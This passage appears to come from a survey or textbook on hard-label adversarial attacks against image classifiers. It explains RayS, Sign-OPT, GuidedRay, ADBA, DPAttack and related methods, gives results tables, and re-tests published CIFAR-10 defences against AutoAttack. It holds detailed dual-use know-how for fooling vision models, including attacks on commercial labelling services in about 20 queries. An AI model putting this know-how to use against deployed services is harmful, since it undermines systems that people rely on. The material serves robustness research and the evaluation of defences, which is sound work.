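The attacker wants the direction $d$ with the smallest $g(d)$. Each label is still a yes-or-no answer, but a small change in $d$ usually changes $g(d)$ only slightly, so the attacker can estimate a gradient of $g$ and use it to reduce $g(d)$.

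The attacker measures $g$ by binary search. It finds a distance at which the label is wrong, tries half that distance, and keeps halving the interval that contains the boundary. About ten queries shrink an interval of length 1 to 0.001. OPT estimates the gradient from differences between values of $g$, so it must run this search in every random direction it tries.

Sign-OPT replaces OPT's binary search with a single query. To check whether turning from $d$ towards a random direction $u$ helps, it tests an image in the new direction at the old distance $g(d)$. The boundary is closer in the new direction if the label is wrong, and further away if it is still correct. The attack repeats this for typically 200 random directions, adds them up with signs set by the results, and uses the sum to adjust $d$. At ten queries per binary search, OPT would need about 2,000 queries for the same number of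 comparisons.

Sign-OPT's gradient estimate takes few queries but is rough. Ma and colleagues derived the expected cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient, where 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means none. With $q$ mutually perpendicular random directions and $D$ pixel values, it is approximately $\sqrt{2q/(\pi D)}$. For $q = 200$, that is 0.20 on CIFAR-10 images but only 0.03 on 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet images.

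### How RayS searches

Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, kept the distance $g(d)$ but dropped the gradient. They restrict each entry of $d$ to +1 or −1, so that every pixel value moves by the same amount, up or down. The distance $r$ is then simply the largest change to any pixel value, and the attack succeeds as soon as it finds a direction with $g(d) \le \varepsilon$. (Their pseudocode measures $r$ as an L2 distance, which is $\sqrt{D}$ times larger.)

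Like Square Attack, RayS thus relies on the tendency of successful L∞ attacks to use the full budget on nearly every pixel value. Still, $2^D$ directions remain, about $10^{925}$ for a CIFAR-10 image, so RayS searches them greedily. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Start with the direction in which every entry is +1.
2. Flip the sign of one entry.
3. Query the model once in the new direction, at the best distance found so far. If the label is correct, reject the flip.
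4. If the label is wrong, use binary search to find the new, shorter distance, and keep the flip.
5. Move on to the next entry, returning to the first after the last.

The fast check in step 3 saves most of the queries. One query is normally enough to rule out a flip that does not improve on the current best, so RayS needs to find an exact distance only when a flip passes this check.

The binary search printed in the paper has its two branches swapped. The correct version starts with `start = 0`, where the label is correct, and `end` at the current best distance, where the fast check has just found a wrong label. It then repeats:

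- Set `mid` halfway between `start` and `end`, and query the model there.
- If the label is still correct, the boundary lies further out, so set `start = mid`.
- If the label is wrong, the boundary lies closer in, so set `end = mid`.

When the interval is short enough, the search returns `end`, which always has a wrong label. The printed version instead lowers `end` when the label is correct and raises `start` when it is wrong. Suppose the current best distance is 0.9 and the new boundary is at 0.3. The printed search would find a wrong label at 0.45, raise `start` to 0.45, and converge to 0.9, so RayS would reject a flip that cuts the distance by two thirds. With the boundary at 0.6, it would converge to zero and return a distance at which the label is correct. The published results could not have come from such a search, so the printed version is almost certainly a misprint.

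Flipping one entry at a time is too slow for photographs. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the version that Chen and Gu used in all their experiments flips whole blocks. It treats the image as one long list of pixel values and flips the entire list, then each half, then each quarter, until a block contains a single value. The tester chooses little beyond the query budget, because the attack has no step size or sampling noise to tune. It also involves no randomness, so repeating RayS on a deterministic model gives the same result, unlike restarting PGD from a new random point.

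### A worked example

Consider an image with two pixel values and a model whose score for the correct class, minus its score for the only rival, is

$$0.9 + \delta_1 - 2\delta_2,$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the changes to the two values. The predicted class changes when this falls below zero.

In the direction (1, 1), a change of size $r$ gives a score of $0.9 + r - 2r = 0.9 - r$, so the boundary is at $r = 0.9$. RayS then flips the first sign to get the direction (−1, 1), where the score is $0.9 - 3r$. It checks this direction at $r = 0.9$, where the score is $-1.8$. The label is wrong there, so RayS keeps the flip. About ten binary-search queries then find the boundary at $r = 0.3$.

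RayS then flips the second sign, which gives (−1, −1), and checks this direction at distance 0.3. The score is $0.9 - 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.2$. The label is correct, so RayS rejects the flip after one query. The final distance is 0.3, and no smaller L∞ change could alter the label, because changing each pixel value by at most $r$ lowers the score by at most $3r$.

### What greedy search guarantees

Greedy search is exact here because the model is linear. If the score is $b + \sum_j w_j \delta_j$, the distance in direction $d$ is

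$$g(d) = \frac{b}{-\sum_j w_j d_j}$$

whenever the sum in the denominator is negative. Each sign contributes its own term to the sum, so the best sign for one pixel value doesn't depend on any of the others. One pass over the pixel values finds them all.

This assumes that the starting direction reaches the boundary. If the score is $0.9 + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3$, increasing all three values never changes the label, and neither does flipping any one sign. The distance to the boundary is infinite in all of these directions, so the search cannot tell which single flip is better. The block version avoids this problem by first flipping every sign in the image at once.

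In a neural network, the effect of one pixel can depend on the others. Suppose the score is

$$0.4 + 0.6(\delta_1 + \delta_2) - 4\delta_1\delta_2.$$

The direction (1, 1) reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.5. Flipping either sign alone makes the last term positive, so the label never changes and RayS rejects both flips. Flipping both signs together would reduce the distance to 0.2. With two pixel values, the block version would find this double flip immediately, but in a photograph the signs that need to change together may not form a block.

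Chen and Gu therefore prove only that the simple version, given enough queries, ends at a local optimum, meaning a direction that no single flip can improve. If such a flip existed, the next pass over the pixel values would find it. For this guarantee to hold, the printed loop needs another small correction, because it returns to the start just before it reaches the last pixel value. The restated version in *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers every block.

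The proof also assumes that each search returns the true distance. A ray might enter a misclassified region and leave it before the point that the fast check tests, and RayS would then reject a good flip.

On large images, RayS rarely runs long enough for the guarantee to apply. For a 224 by 224 image, working through every division up to 4,096 blocks takes at least 8,191 queries. A run of 10,000 queries therefore ends, at best, partway through blocks of about 18 pixel values, long before RayS flips single values. On a CIFAR-10 image, RayS needs at least 7,167 queries to complete its first pass over single values.

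Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, tried to explain why the search works so well. They show that the block version approximates the sign of the gradient, provided that it picks a nearly optimal block at every stage. The bound weakens as errors accumulate, and the theorem doesn't specify how large they will be. Their measurements on 1,000 ImageNet images provide more direct support, because the direction found by RayS became steadily more similar to the gradient's sign as the attack made more queries. The match need not be close, since earlier work cited in the paper found that getting the signs right for the largest 20% to 30% of gradient entries gave success rates above 70%.

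The theorem for the simple version is less informative about RayS, because it assumes independent random directions instead of greedy flips. It does imply that random guessing would take about 15 trillion guesses for a 50% chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image, even with the most favourable constant in the bound.

### Results on naturally trained models

Chen and Gu tested four attacks on 1,000 correctly classified images per model, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The next table gives attack success rates.

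| Data and model | ε | OPT | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), small network | 0.3 | 20.9% | 62.8% | 91.2% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.031 | 31.0% | 60.1% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 14.2% | 36.0% | 19.9% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | 0.05 | 21.9% | 39.9% | 23.7% | 98.9% |

On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump succeeded about as often as RayS but took a median of 714 queries, compared with 344 for RayS. Their success rates differed much more on ImageNet.

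The median query counts there cover only successful attacks, so a weak attack can have a low median simply because it succeeds only on the easiest images. On the ResNet-50, the median was 183 queries for HopSkipJump and 296 for RayS. HopSkipJump had succeeded on about 10% of all images after 183 queries, while RayS had succeeded on about half after 296. In their own comparison of many attacks, Zheng and colleagues found that images far from the decision boundary needed more queries across a variety of methods.

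The comparison also favours RayS because the other attacks mainly minimise L2 distance. All three have L∞ extensions, but none had been optimised for that norm. In the two-pixel example, the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary is (−0.18, 0.36), which has a length of 0.40 and a largest pixel change of 0.36. RayS finds (−0.3, 0.3), which is slightly longer at 0.42 but changes no pixel by more than 0.3. The gap in largest pixel change is wider with many pixels. For a linear model with 150,528 weights drawn from a normal distribution, the L2 solution's largest pixel change would be nearly four times the L∞ optimum. The results show that RayS is much better at L∞ attacks on large images, but they don't show how the attacks rank for L2.

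Later tests confirm the high success rates, but the number of queries varies. In *ADBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) repeated the ImageNet comparison at the same ε and query limit. On a ResNet-50, RayS succeeded on 98.8% of images, Sign-OPT on 22.5% and HopSkipJump on 12.7%. But RayS took 1,244 queries on average, compared with 574 in the original test and 522 reported by Liu and colleagues for a sample of 200 images. Wang and colleagues used newer weights for the network, which may explain much of the increase, as query counts appear to depend on the weights as well as the architecture.

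RayS needs more queries to fool some recent models. Liu and colleagues also attacked a large CLIP model, which matches images to text descriptions, on photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. At ε = 0.05, RayS succeeded on 51% of images within 1,000 queries, compared with 89.5% on their ResNet-50. With 30,000 queries, its success rate on CLIP rose to 96.5%. This CLIP model had no defence, so a test that stopped at 1,000 queries would have greatly overstated its robustness.

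### Targeted attacks

RayS as published is an untargeted L∞ attack, so it succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular class, and most directions never reach it. Yuan and colleagues ran RayS with a target class and a limit of 5,000 queries. It succeeded on 38.9% of images on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 3.0% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and none on ImageNet (1,000 classes). The perturbation limit on ImageNet was ε = 0.2, four times the limit in the untargeted tests.

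The GuidedRay attack changes the starting direction. It takes a real image of the target class and assigns each pixel value +1 if that image is brighter than the original there, or −1 if it is darker. The resulting direction doesn't record how large each difference is, so following it may not reach the target class. On ImageNet, 10.1% of these directions reached the target class, compared with 0.5% of directions made from images of other classes.

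GuidedRay tries many variants of the reference image, made by adding noise or by rotating, cropping or recolouring it. It tests each resulting direction with one query and starts the RayS search from the first that succeeds. With one reference image and 5,000 queries, it succeeded on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 40.2% of ImageNet images. HopSkipJump, the best older attack, reached 35.5% on ImageNet from the same reference image, so GuidedRay improved on it much less than on RayS. With thirty reference images, GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet rose to 77.4%.

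An attack's targeted success on an undefended network is a poor predictor of its success on a defended one. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, GuidedRay succeeded on only 5.7% of images at ε = 0.03.

### Fewer queries per direction

Most newer L∞ attacks keep the RayS framework and try to use fewer queries. ADBA, by Wang and colleagues, avoids most of the binary search. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both new directions at the same distance. If only one gives a wrong label, that direction is better, and the attacker doesn't need to find the exact distance to the decision boundary in either direction. If both or neither give a wrong label, ADBA tries another distance.

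The best distance to test is the median of the likely boundary distances, where each direction has a 50% chance of giving a wrong label. If the two directions are independent, exactly one gives a wrong label half of the time, so the attack needs two attempts on average. Each attempt takes two queries, so a comparison takes four on average. In practice, the version based on the median took between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison.

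Wang and colleagues compare this with about ten queries for a binary search in RayS, roughly 2.5 times as many. The reduction in queries over a whole attack is often smaller, because RayS rejects many flips after one query. On the ResNet-50, the average fell from 1,244 queries to 686, a factor of 1.8. On VGG-19, an older convolutional network, it fell from 470 to 198, a factor of 2.4.

DPAttack, from Liu and colleagues, starts from a better direction than the all +1s that RayS uses. It splits the image into small squares, breaks each into frequencies as JPEG compression does, and adds random noise that is strongest at the frequencies that vary most within the image. The sign of the change this makes to each pixel value gives the starting direction without using any queries. On a ResNet-50, the average distance to the boundary in this direction was 0.078, compared with 0.518 for the RayS start.

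The random noise leaves runs of neighbouring pixel values with the same sign. DPAttack flips the sign of each run as a unit, whereas the fixed blocks in RayS would often split these runs. For an ImageNet picture, this groups about 150,000 pixel values into 6,000 to 20,000 runs.

The table gives success rates at ε = 0.05 on that ResNet-50, using the DPAttack variant that chooses its square size for each image.

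| Query limit | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 200 | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Nearly all of DPAttack's advantage comes in the early queries. With 5,000 queries per image, a tester would learn the same about this model from any of the three attacks, but an outsider with 50 queries would succeed more than three times as often with DPAttack as with RayS. Such small query budgets are realistic for attacks on commercial services. At the same ε, DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images on four commercial labelling services, including Google Cloud Vision, with about 20 queries on average.

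### Surrogate gradients and momentum

Other recent work improves Sign-OPT, whose main weakness is its inaccurate gradient. Prior-OPT, which Ma and colleagues published in 2025, adds information from surrogates. It works in four steps:

1. Find where the current direction crosses the surrogate's decision boundary. This costs no queries to the target.
2. Compute the surrogate's gradient at that point. Ma and colleagues prove that the gradient of its margin there is proportional to the gradient of its own $g$.
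3. Draw random directions perpendicular to the surrogate's gradient, test each with Sign-OPT's single query to the target, and combine them into one vector.
4. Measure on the target, by binary search, how much $g$ changes along the surrogate's gradient and along the combined vector. Weight each by the result.

The last step protects the attack from a poor surrogate. If moving along the surrogate's gradient barely changes the distance on the target, the attack gives that gradient little weight. Prior-Sign-OPT, a simpler variant, uses only the sign of each change, so it cannot distinguish a good surrogate from a mediocre one.

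ARS-OPT, published by Xu and colleagues in December 2025, tries to make better use of gradient estimates rather than improve the estimates themselves. It uses momentum, a running record of earlier steps. At each iteration it blends the current direction with this record and estimates the gradient at the blended direction, slightly ahead of the current one. For an idealised version and a smooth, convex $g$, Xu and colleagues prove that the remaining error after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$, compared with $(\ln T)/T$ for Sign-OPT. Neural networks don't satisfy the convexity assumption, so the proof suggests why momentum might help but doesn't guarantee that it will. PARS-OPT combines momentum with surrogate gradients.

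Xu and colleagues compared these attacks by the mean L2 distance between the original and misclassified images after a fixed number of queries, where a smaller distance means a stronger attack. The table gives their untargeted results on 1,000 ImageNet images. Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT used two surrogate models for each target model.

| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin Transformer, 2,000 queries | Swin Transformer, 10,000 |
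|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| Prior-OPT | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 |
| PARS-OPT | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

Surrogates account for most of the improvement. After 2,000 queries on Inception-v4, Prior-OPT reached a distance of 13.42, compared with 48.23 for Sign-OPT. ARS-OPT, which uses momentum alone, did better than Sign-OPT on the Swin Transformer, a network that processes an image in patches, but ended slightly behind it on Inception-v4. Momentum helped more in targeted attacks. After 20,000 queries on the Swin Transformer, the distance was 6.96 with ARS-OPT and 19.95 with Sign-OPT.

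Prior-OPT's performance also depends on the choice of surrogate. Ma and colleagues attacked a vision transformer using Prior-OPT with only a convolutional ResNet-50 as surrogate, and it ended at 5.20 after 10,000 queries, worse than Sign-OPT's 4.57. Adding a transformer-based surrogate lowered this to 3.61. The weighting limits the damage from a poor surrogate, but measuring the weights takes queries that Sign-OPT can use elsewhere.

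The December 2025 comparison also reports success rates on a CLIP model, counting an attack as successful if the root-mean-square change per pixel value was below about 0.032. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images, ARS-OPT on 30.7%, Prior-OPT on 73.4% and PARS-OPT on 78.8%. These rates are not comparable with the L∞ results for RayS, because an L2 limit allows large changes to a few pixels. Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT also require suitable surrogate models, whereas RayS needs only the target's labels.

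## Published defences re-tested with RayS

Almost any competent attack defeats an undefended network, so the results above don't show whether RayS is useful for testing a defence. Chen and Gu also ran it on five CIFAR-10 defences, using 1,000 test images, ε = 0.031 and at most 40,000 queries per image. On three of the five, accuracy was far lower under RayS than under PGD, although RayS uses only the model's predicted labels and PGD uses its weights.

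Adversarial training and TRADES were already well established. TRADES trains a network to classify each clean image correctly and to give nearly the same probabilities for an attacked copy. The other three, all from 2019 or 2020, change how the training examples are made:

- SENSE (sensible adversarial training) stops perturbing a training image once the loss passes a threshold, so the network trains on milder examples.
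- Feature Scattering makes its examples without using labels, by disturbing the network's internal features. It then trains with label smoothing, which assigns some probability to the wrong classes.
- Adversarial Interpolation perturbs images by a scheme that interpolates between them, and alters the labels as well.

The table gives accuracy under each attack. SignHunter is a score-based attack that estimates only the sign of each gradient entry.

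| Defence | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | SignHunter | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 50.6% | 51.5% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| SENSE | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.9% | 61.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature Scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 54.8% | 67.3% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.0% | 75.3% | 68.9% | 73.6% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

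Both PGD columns use 100 steps. Adversarial Interpolation looks 19 points more robust than TRADES under PGD with cross-entropy, but is 10 points less robust under RayS. All three newer defences also fall below plain adversarial training under RayS. Sampling error on 1,000 images is about 3 points, much too small to explain the change between attacks.

HopSkipJump, a weaker decision-based attack, would have given only slight evidence that PGD overestimated the robustness of these defences. It reduced accuracy to 70.5% on Adversarial Interpolation (below the PGD figure), 70.0% on Feature Scattering (almost the same as under PGD) and 66.6% on SENSE (above the PGD figure).

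### Average decision boundary distance

Chen and Gu also report the average decision boundary distance, or ADBD. For $N$ test images, it is

$$\mathrm{ADBD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the shortest L∞ distance at which the attack found a wrong label for image $i$. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.031 treats an image with a boundary at 0.032 the same as one with a boundary at 0.2. ADBD keeps that difference, and it doesn't depend on ε. PGD cannot supply it, because PGD never leaves the permitted region and so finds no boundary for the images it fails on.

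RayS gave an ADBD of 0.038 for adversarial training and 0.040 for TRADES, but only 0.029 to 0.031 for the three newer defences. Sign-OPT, which is poor at L∞ attacks, greatly overestimated the distances but still separated the same two groups, with 0.202 and 0.196 for the established defences and 0.169 to 0.175 for the newer ones. Its robust accuracy figures, all between 84% and 89%, did not separate them. ADBD may rank defences correctly even when the attack is far too weak to measure robust accuracy, though five models are too few to be sure.

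Like robust accuracy, a measured ADBD is only an upper bound, since a closer boundary may exist. It is also a mean, so it can differ between models with similar robust accuracy at a given perturbation budget. On the leaderboard that Chen and Gu published with their code, MMA has 47.7% accuracy under RayS and Adversarial Interpolation has 46.9%, but their ADBDs are 0.0345 and 0.0305. MMA training is designed to push the boundary away from each image, which may explain its larger ADBD.

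### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein tested the same three newer defences in 2020 with AutoAttack, and found even less robustness than RayS had. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

1. APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with cross-entropy.
2. APGD with a targeted loss, run once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
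3. FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, aimed at the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

The three white-box attacks take 100 steps per run. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range of a pixel value, so that it explores widely before refining what it finds with smaller steps. At fixed points in the run, it checks whether at least 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. If not, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check.

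The second attack uses a version of the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, loss. ("Logits" are the raw scores.) In its untargeted form, the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the true class scores 5 and the next two score 4 and 1, the loss is $-(5-4)/(5-1) = -0.25$. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the loss is still −0.25. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing either. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss therefore cannot be weakened by rescaling the scores.

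The denominator uses the third-highest score because, with the second-highest, it would equal the numerator whenever the image is correctly classified, and the loss would always be −1. For a chosen target class $t$, the numerator becomes $z_y - z_t$ and the denominator becomes $z_{(1)} - (z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})/2$, so that the loss doesn't become constant when the target ranks third.

The next table gives the 2020 results on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

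| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| SENSE | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Feature Scattering | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |

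The SENSE, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation papers had reported robust accuracies of 57.23%, 60.6% and 68.7%. Such overestimates were not unusual. AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of 48 of 49 deterministic models, 13 of them by more than 10 points.

Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks. It was at most 12 points behind the best attack on any model, while the worst shortfall was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy. However, Square Attack was the strongest single attack on all nine MNIST models. On one CIFAR-10 defence, it reduced accuracy to 20.44%, compared with 32.34% for targeted DLR and 79.28% for FAB.

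### How close RayS comes to AutoAttack

The RayS leaderboard lists 16 models, 11 of which also appear in the AutoAttack results. Matching them takes care because different networks can share a name. For example, the leaderboard has two adversarially trained networks, the original with 50.7% accuracy under RayS and a retrained one with 54.0%. The original has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, a gap of 6.7 points. Comparing that figure with the retrained network's would give a gap of 10 points and make a sound defence look suspicious.

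| Defence | Clean accuracy (RayS / AutoAttack test) | RayS | AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RST | 89.7% / 89.69% | 64.6% | 59.53% | 5.1 |
| UAT++ | 86.5% / 86.46% | 62.1% | 56.03% | 6.1 |
| Pretraining | 87.1% / 87.11% | 60.1% | 54.92% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training, stopped early | 85.3% / 85.34% | 58.6% | 53.42% | 5.2 |
| TRADES | 85.4% / 84.92% | 57.3% | 53.08% | 4.2 |
| Adversarial training, original | 87.1% / 87.14% | 50.7% | 44.04% | 6.7 |
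| Fast adversarial training | 83.8% / 83.34% | 50.1% | 43.21% | 6.9 |
| MMA | 84.4% / 84.36% | 47.7% | 41.44% | 6.3 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.0% / 90.25% | 46.9% | 36.45% | 10.5 |
| Feature Scattering | 91.3% / 89.98% | 44.5% | 36.64% | 7.9 |
| SENSE | 91.9% / 91.51% | 43.9% | 34.22% | 9.7 |

RST, UAT++ and Pretraining are forms of adversarial training that use extra data. Clean accuracies that match after rounding suggest that the same network was tested. In the other five rows, the networks or the test images may differ. The leaderboard is meant to cover all 10,000 images, but its figures for TRADES, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation are identical to those from the 1,000-image test. Both sets of figures probably come from the same run, so the gaps for these three defences could be off by about 3 points.

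Accuracy under RayS is 4 to 7 points higher than under AutoAttack for the first eight defences and 8 to 10 points higher for the last three. RayS still exposed most of the false robustness. On Adversarial Interpolation, for instance, accuracy was 28 points lower under RayS than under PGD, and AutoAttack lowered it by only 10 more.

The gap limits what a RayS test can detect. RayS left MMA with 47.7% accuracy, close to the 47.2% its developers reported, but AutoAttack lowered it to 41.44%. RayS cannot reveal an overestimate of about 6 points because its shortfall is about as large. On 12 of the 16 leaderboard models, RayS left more accuracy than the developers had reported. Chen and Gu warn that this can happen with truly robust models, and refer readers to AutoAttack for the best current estimate.

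Part of the shortfall comes from the greedy search, which can get stuck at a local optimum. More queries are unlikely to close the gap, because accuracy on the five defended models levelled off after about 10,000.

The theory of Liu and colleagues doesn't give a tight estimate either. They compare RayS with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. On Adversarial Interpolation, FGSM leaves about 77% accuracy and RayS 46.9%, so RayS clearly finds a better direction than the gradient at the original image gives. The theorem for the block version, however, uses the gradient at the boundary point that RayS has reached, which may point in a very different direction.

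### Why the losses misled the attacks

Chen and Gu noticed that results on the three unsound defences depended more on the attack's loss than on its access to the model. PGD with the margin loss and Square Attack, which uses the same loss but no gradients, gave results within half a point of each other on all three, so useless gradients in the ordinary sense can't be the main problem.

Their explanation is that a loss can be a poor measure of how close a correctly classified image is to being misclassified. Suppose the true class has probability 0.40 in two images. In the first, one other class has 0.38, and in the second, the nine other classes share the remaining 0.60 equally. Cross-entropy is the same for both because it depends only on the true class's probability, but the first image is nearly adversarial. They argue that similar cases exist for the margin loss. RayS compares distances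 to the decision boundary, and a smaller distance is always better for the attacker.

This explanation is probably correct but incomplete. It would apply to any classifier, yet the same losses worked well on adversarial training and TRADES. AutoAttack's targeted DLR attack also relies on a loss, and it beat RayS on all three unsound defences. The problem must come from how particular losses interact with particular models.

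*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) offers a more specific explanation. The gradient of the margin loss has two parts, one that raises the best rival's score and one that lowers the true class's score. If they push a pixel in opposite directions, the attack follows the larger one. Suppose moving a pixel up lowers the true score by 3 per unit and the rival's by 1. The margin shifts by 2 per unit in the attack's favour, so PGD moves the pixel up. If the true score soon levels off, the attack gets stuck. Moving the pixel down might have succeeded, because the rival's score rises in that direction and could overtake the true one.

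To measure the imbalance, Ma and his co-authors take the pixel values on which the two parts disagree and group them by which part is larger. They add up the size of the net gradient in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. The ratio was much higher for several unsound defences than for adversarial training. But the ratio does not measure robustness. MART, a variant of adversarial training, has a higher ratio than SENSE but is 11 points more robust.

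A more direct test removes the true-class term from PGD's loss, so the attack only raises the score of the highest-scoring wrong class. If the account is right, this should make PGD stronger on the unsound models. With the number and size of the steps unchanged, it did so on SENSE, Feature Scattering, Adversarial Interpolation and a similar defence called Bilateral. The same change made PGD weaker on models with ordinary adversarial training, as expected when useful information is discarded.

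The margin decomposition attack builds on this. Each restart uses one part of the loss for the first 20 steps and the full margin for the other 80, and the part used alternates from one restart to the next. Ma and colleagues ran the attack on 17 defences, and on six of them it brought accuracy more than 2 points lower than the best existing untargeted attack did. The table compares it with several other attacks on five of the 17.

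| Defence | PGD | Untargeted DLR | Targeted margin | Targeted DLR | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 54.98% | 53.66% | 52.61% | 52.53% | 52.74% |
| SENSE | 60.61% | 50.54% | 48.40% | 35.94% | 39.91% |
| Feature Scattering | 69.35% | 51.82% | 43.37% | 37.29% | 42.16% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 46.36% | 57.51% | 38.55% | 39.39% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.05% | 52.87% | 66.30% | 37.53% | 45.07% |

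Aiming at one class at a time is not enough by itself. On Adversarial Interpolation, the targeted attack with the ordinary margin loss left 66.30%, while targeted DLR left 37.53%. The DLR gradient suggests a reason. For a correctly classified image, write $z_2$ and $z_3$ for the two highest wrong scores. Differentiating the untargeted loss gives a direction proportional to

$$(z_y - z_3)\,\nabla z_2 \;-\; (z_2 - z_3)\,\nabla z_y \;-\; (z_y - z_2)\,\nabla z_3.$$

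DLR's weight on the true class is the gap between the scores of the two leading rivals. With scores of 10, 2.1 and 2.0, that weight is 0.1, while the leading rival's is 8. DLR therefore puts little weight on the true class when the rivals are nearly tied, and Ma and colleagues get much the same effect by dropping that part of the loss. In the targeted version, the weight changes sign for targets ranked fourth or lower, so the attack raises the true class's score. Ma and colleagues show an Adversarial Interpolation example in which an attack succeeds by raising that score.

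DLR's weighting probably isn't the whole explanation, because the attacks also differ in step size. Targeted DLR and margin decomposition both start with steps of 2ε, while the targeted margin attack used fixed steps of 0.8/255. Ma and colleagues found that larger initial steps clearly helped their own attack.

Label smoothing trains a network to give all wrong classes about the same score, which tends to shrink the gradients of those scores. Ma and colleagues trained the same network with and without it. With adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under margin decomposition barely changed, from 44.70% to 44.54%. A naturally trained network with smoothing had 10.86% accuracy under PGD and 0% under margin decomposition.

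Label smoothing creates false robustness, but only about 7 points in the adversarially trained network. The corresponding gap is 27 points for Feature Scattering and 28 for Adversarial Interpolation, so something else in their training must contribute. Ma and colleagues attribute SENSE's 21-point gap to its loss threshold, but they didn't test this by retraining.

Imbalanced gradients are the better-supported explanation, and they fit Chen and Gu's observation that the loss matters more than access to the model. They matter less in practice now that AutoAttack is standard. A targeted version of Ma and colleagues' attack improved on targeted DLR by at most 1.5 points on any of the 17 defences.

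### Why Square Attack missed what RayS found

Square Attack, run as part of AutoAttack, left 59% to 67% accuracy on the three unsound defences, while RayS left 43% to 47%. Square Attack had 5,000 queries and RayS had 40,000, but this explains little of the difference, because Square Attack still left 55% to 69% in Chen and Gu's own comparison, where the limit was 40,000 queries for every attack.

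PGD remained weaker than RayS on Adversarial Interpolation even with many restarts. Ma and colleagues ran PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps, or 40,000 gradient steps per image, and accuracy was 70.7%. RayS reduced accuracy to 46.9% with 40,000 label queries per image.

Changing the loss helped much more. The same paper ran SPSA with a batch of 8,192 for 100 steps, which takes at least 819,200 queries per image, and then repeated the attack with the decomposed loss.

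| Defence | SPSA, usual loss | SPSA, decomposed loss |
|---|---|---|
| SENSE | 62.1% | 51.2% |
| Feature Scattering | 71.8% | 54.4% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 75.2% | 59.7% |

With its usual loss, SPSA was slightly weaker than PGD on all three defences, so the standard check for gradient masking would not have flagged them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* got a similar result with a much smaller SPSA run, which left accuracy at 73% on Adversarial Interpolation and 67% on Feature Scattering, each within a point of PGD. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39% on both. Other measures did show signs of masking. For example, PGD failed to reduce accuracy to 0% on Adversarial Interpolation even with no limit on the perturbation. A black-box check can therefore miss masking because it uses a loss as misleading as the white-box attack's.

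RayS does not use a loss function, so it avoids the problem of a misleading loss. It may also benefit from starting far outside the perturbation budget. FAB can leave the budget too, and even its untargeted version reduced robust accuracy to between 39% and 41% on the three defences in Croce and Hein's tests, compared with 48% to 49% for untargeted DLR. Ma and colleagues found that FAB's first steps outside the budget reduced the imbalance between the two parts of the gradient.

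### RayS on recent defences

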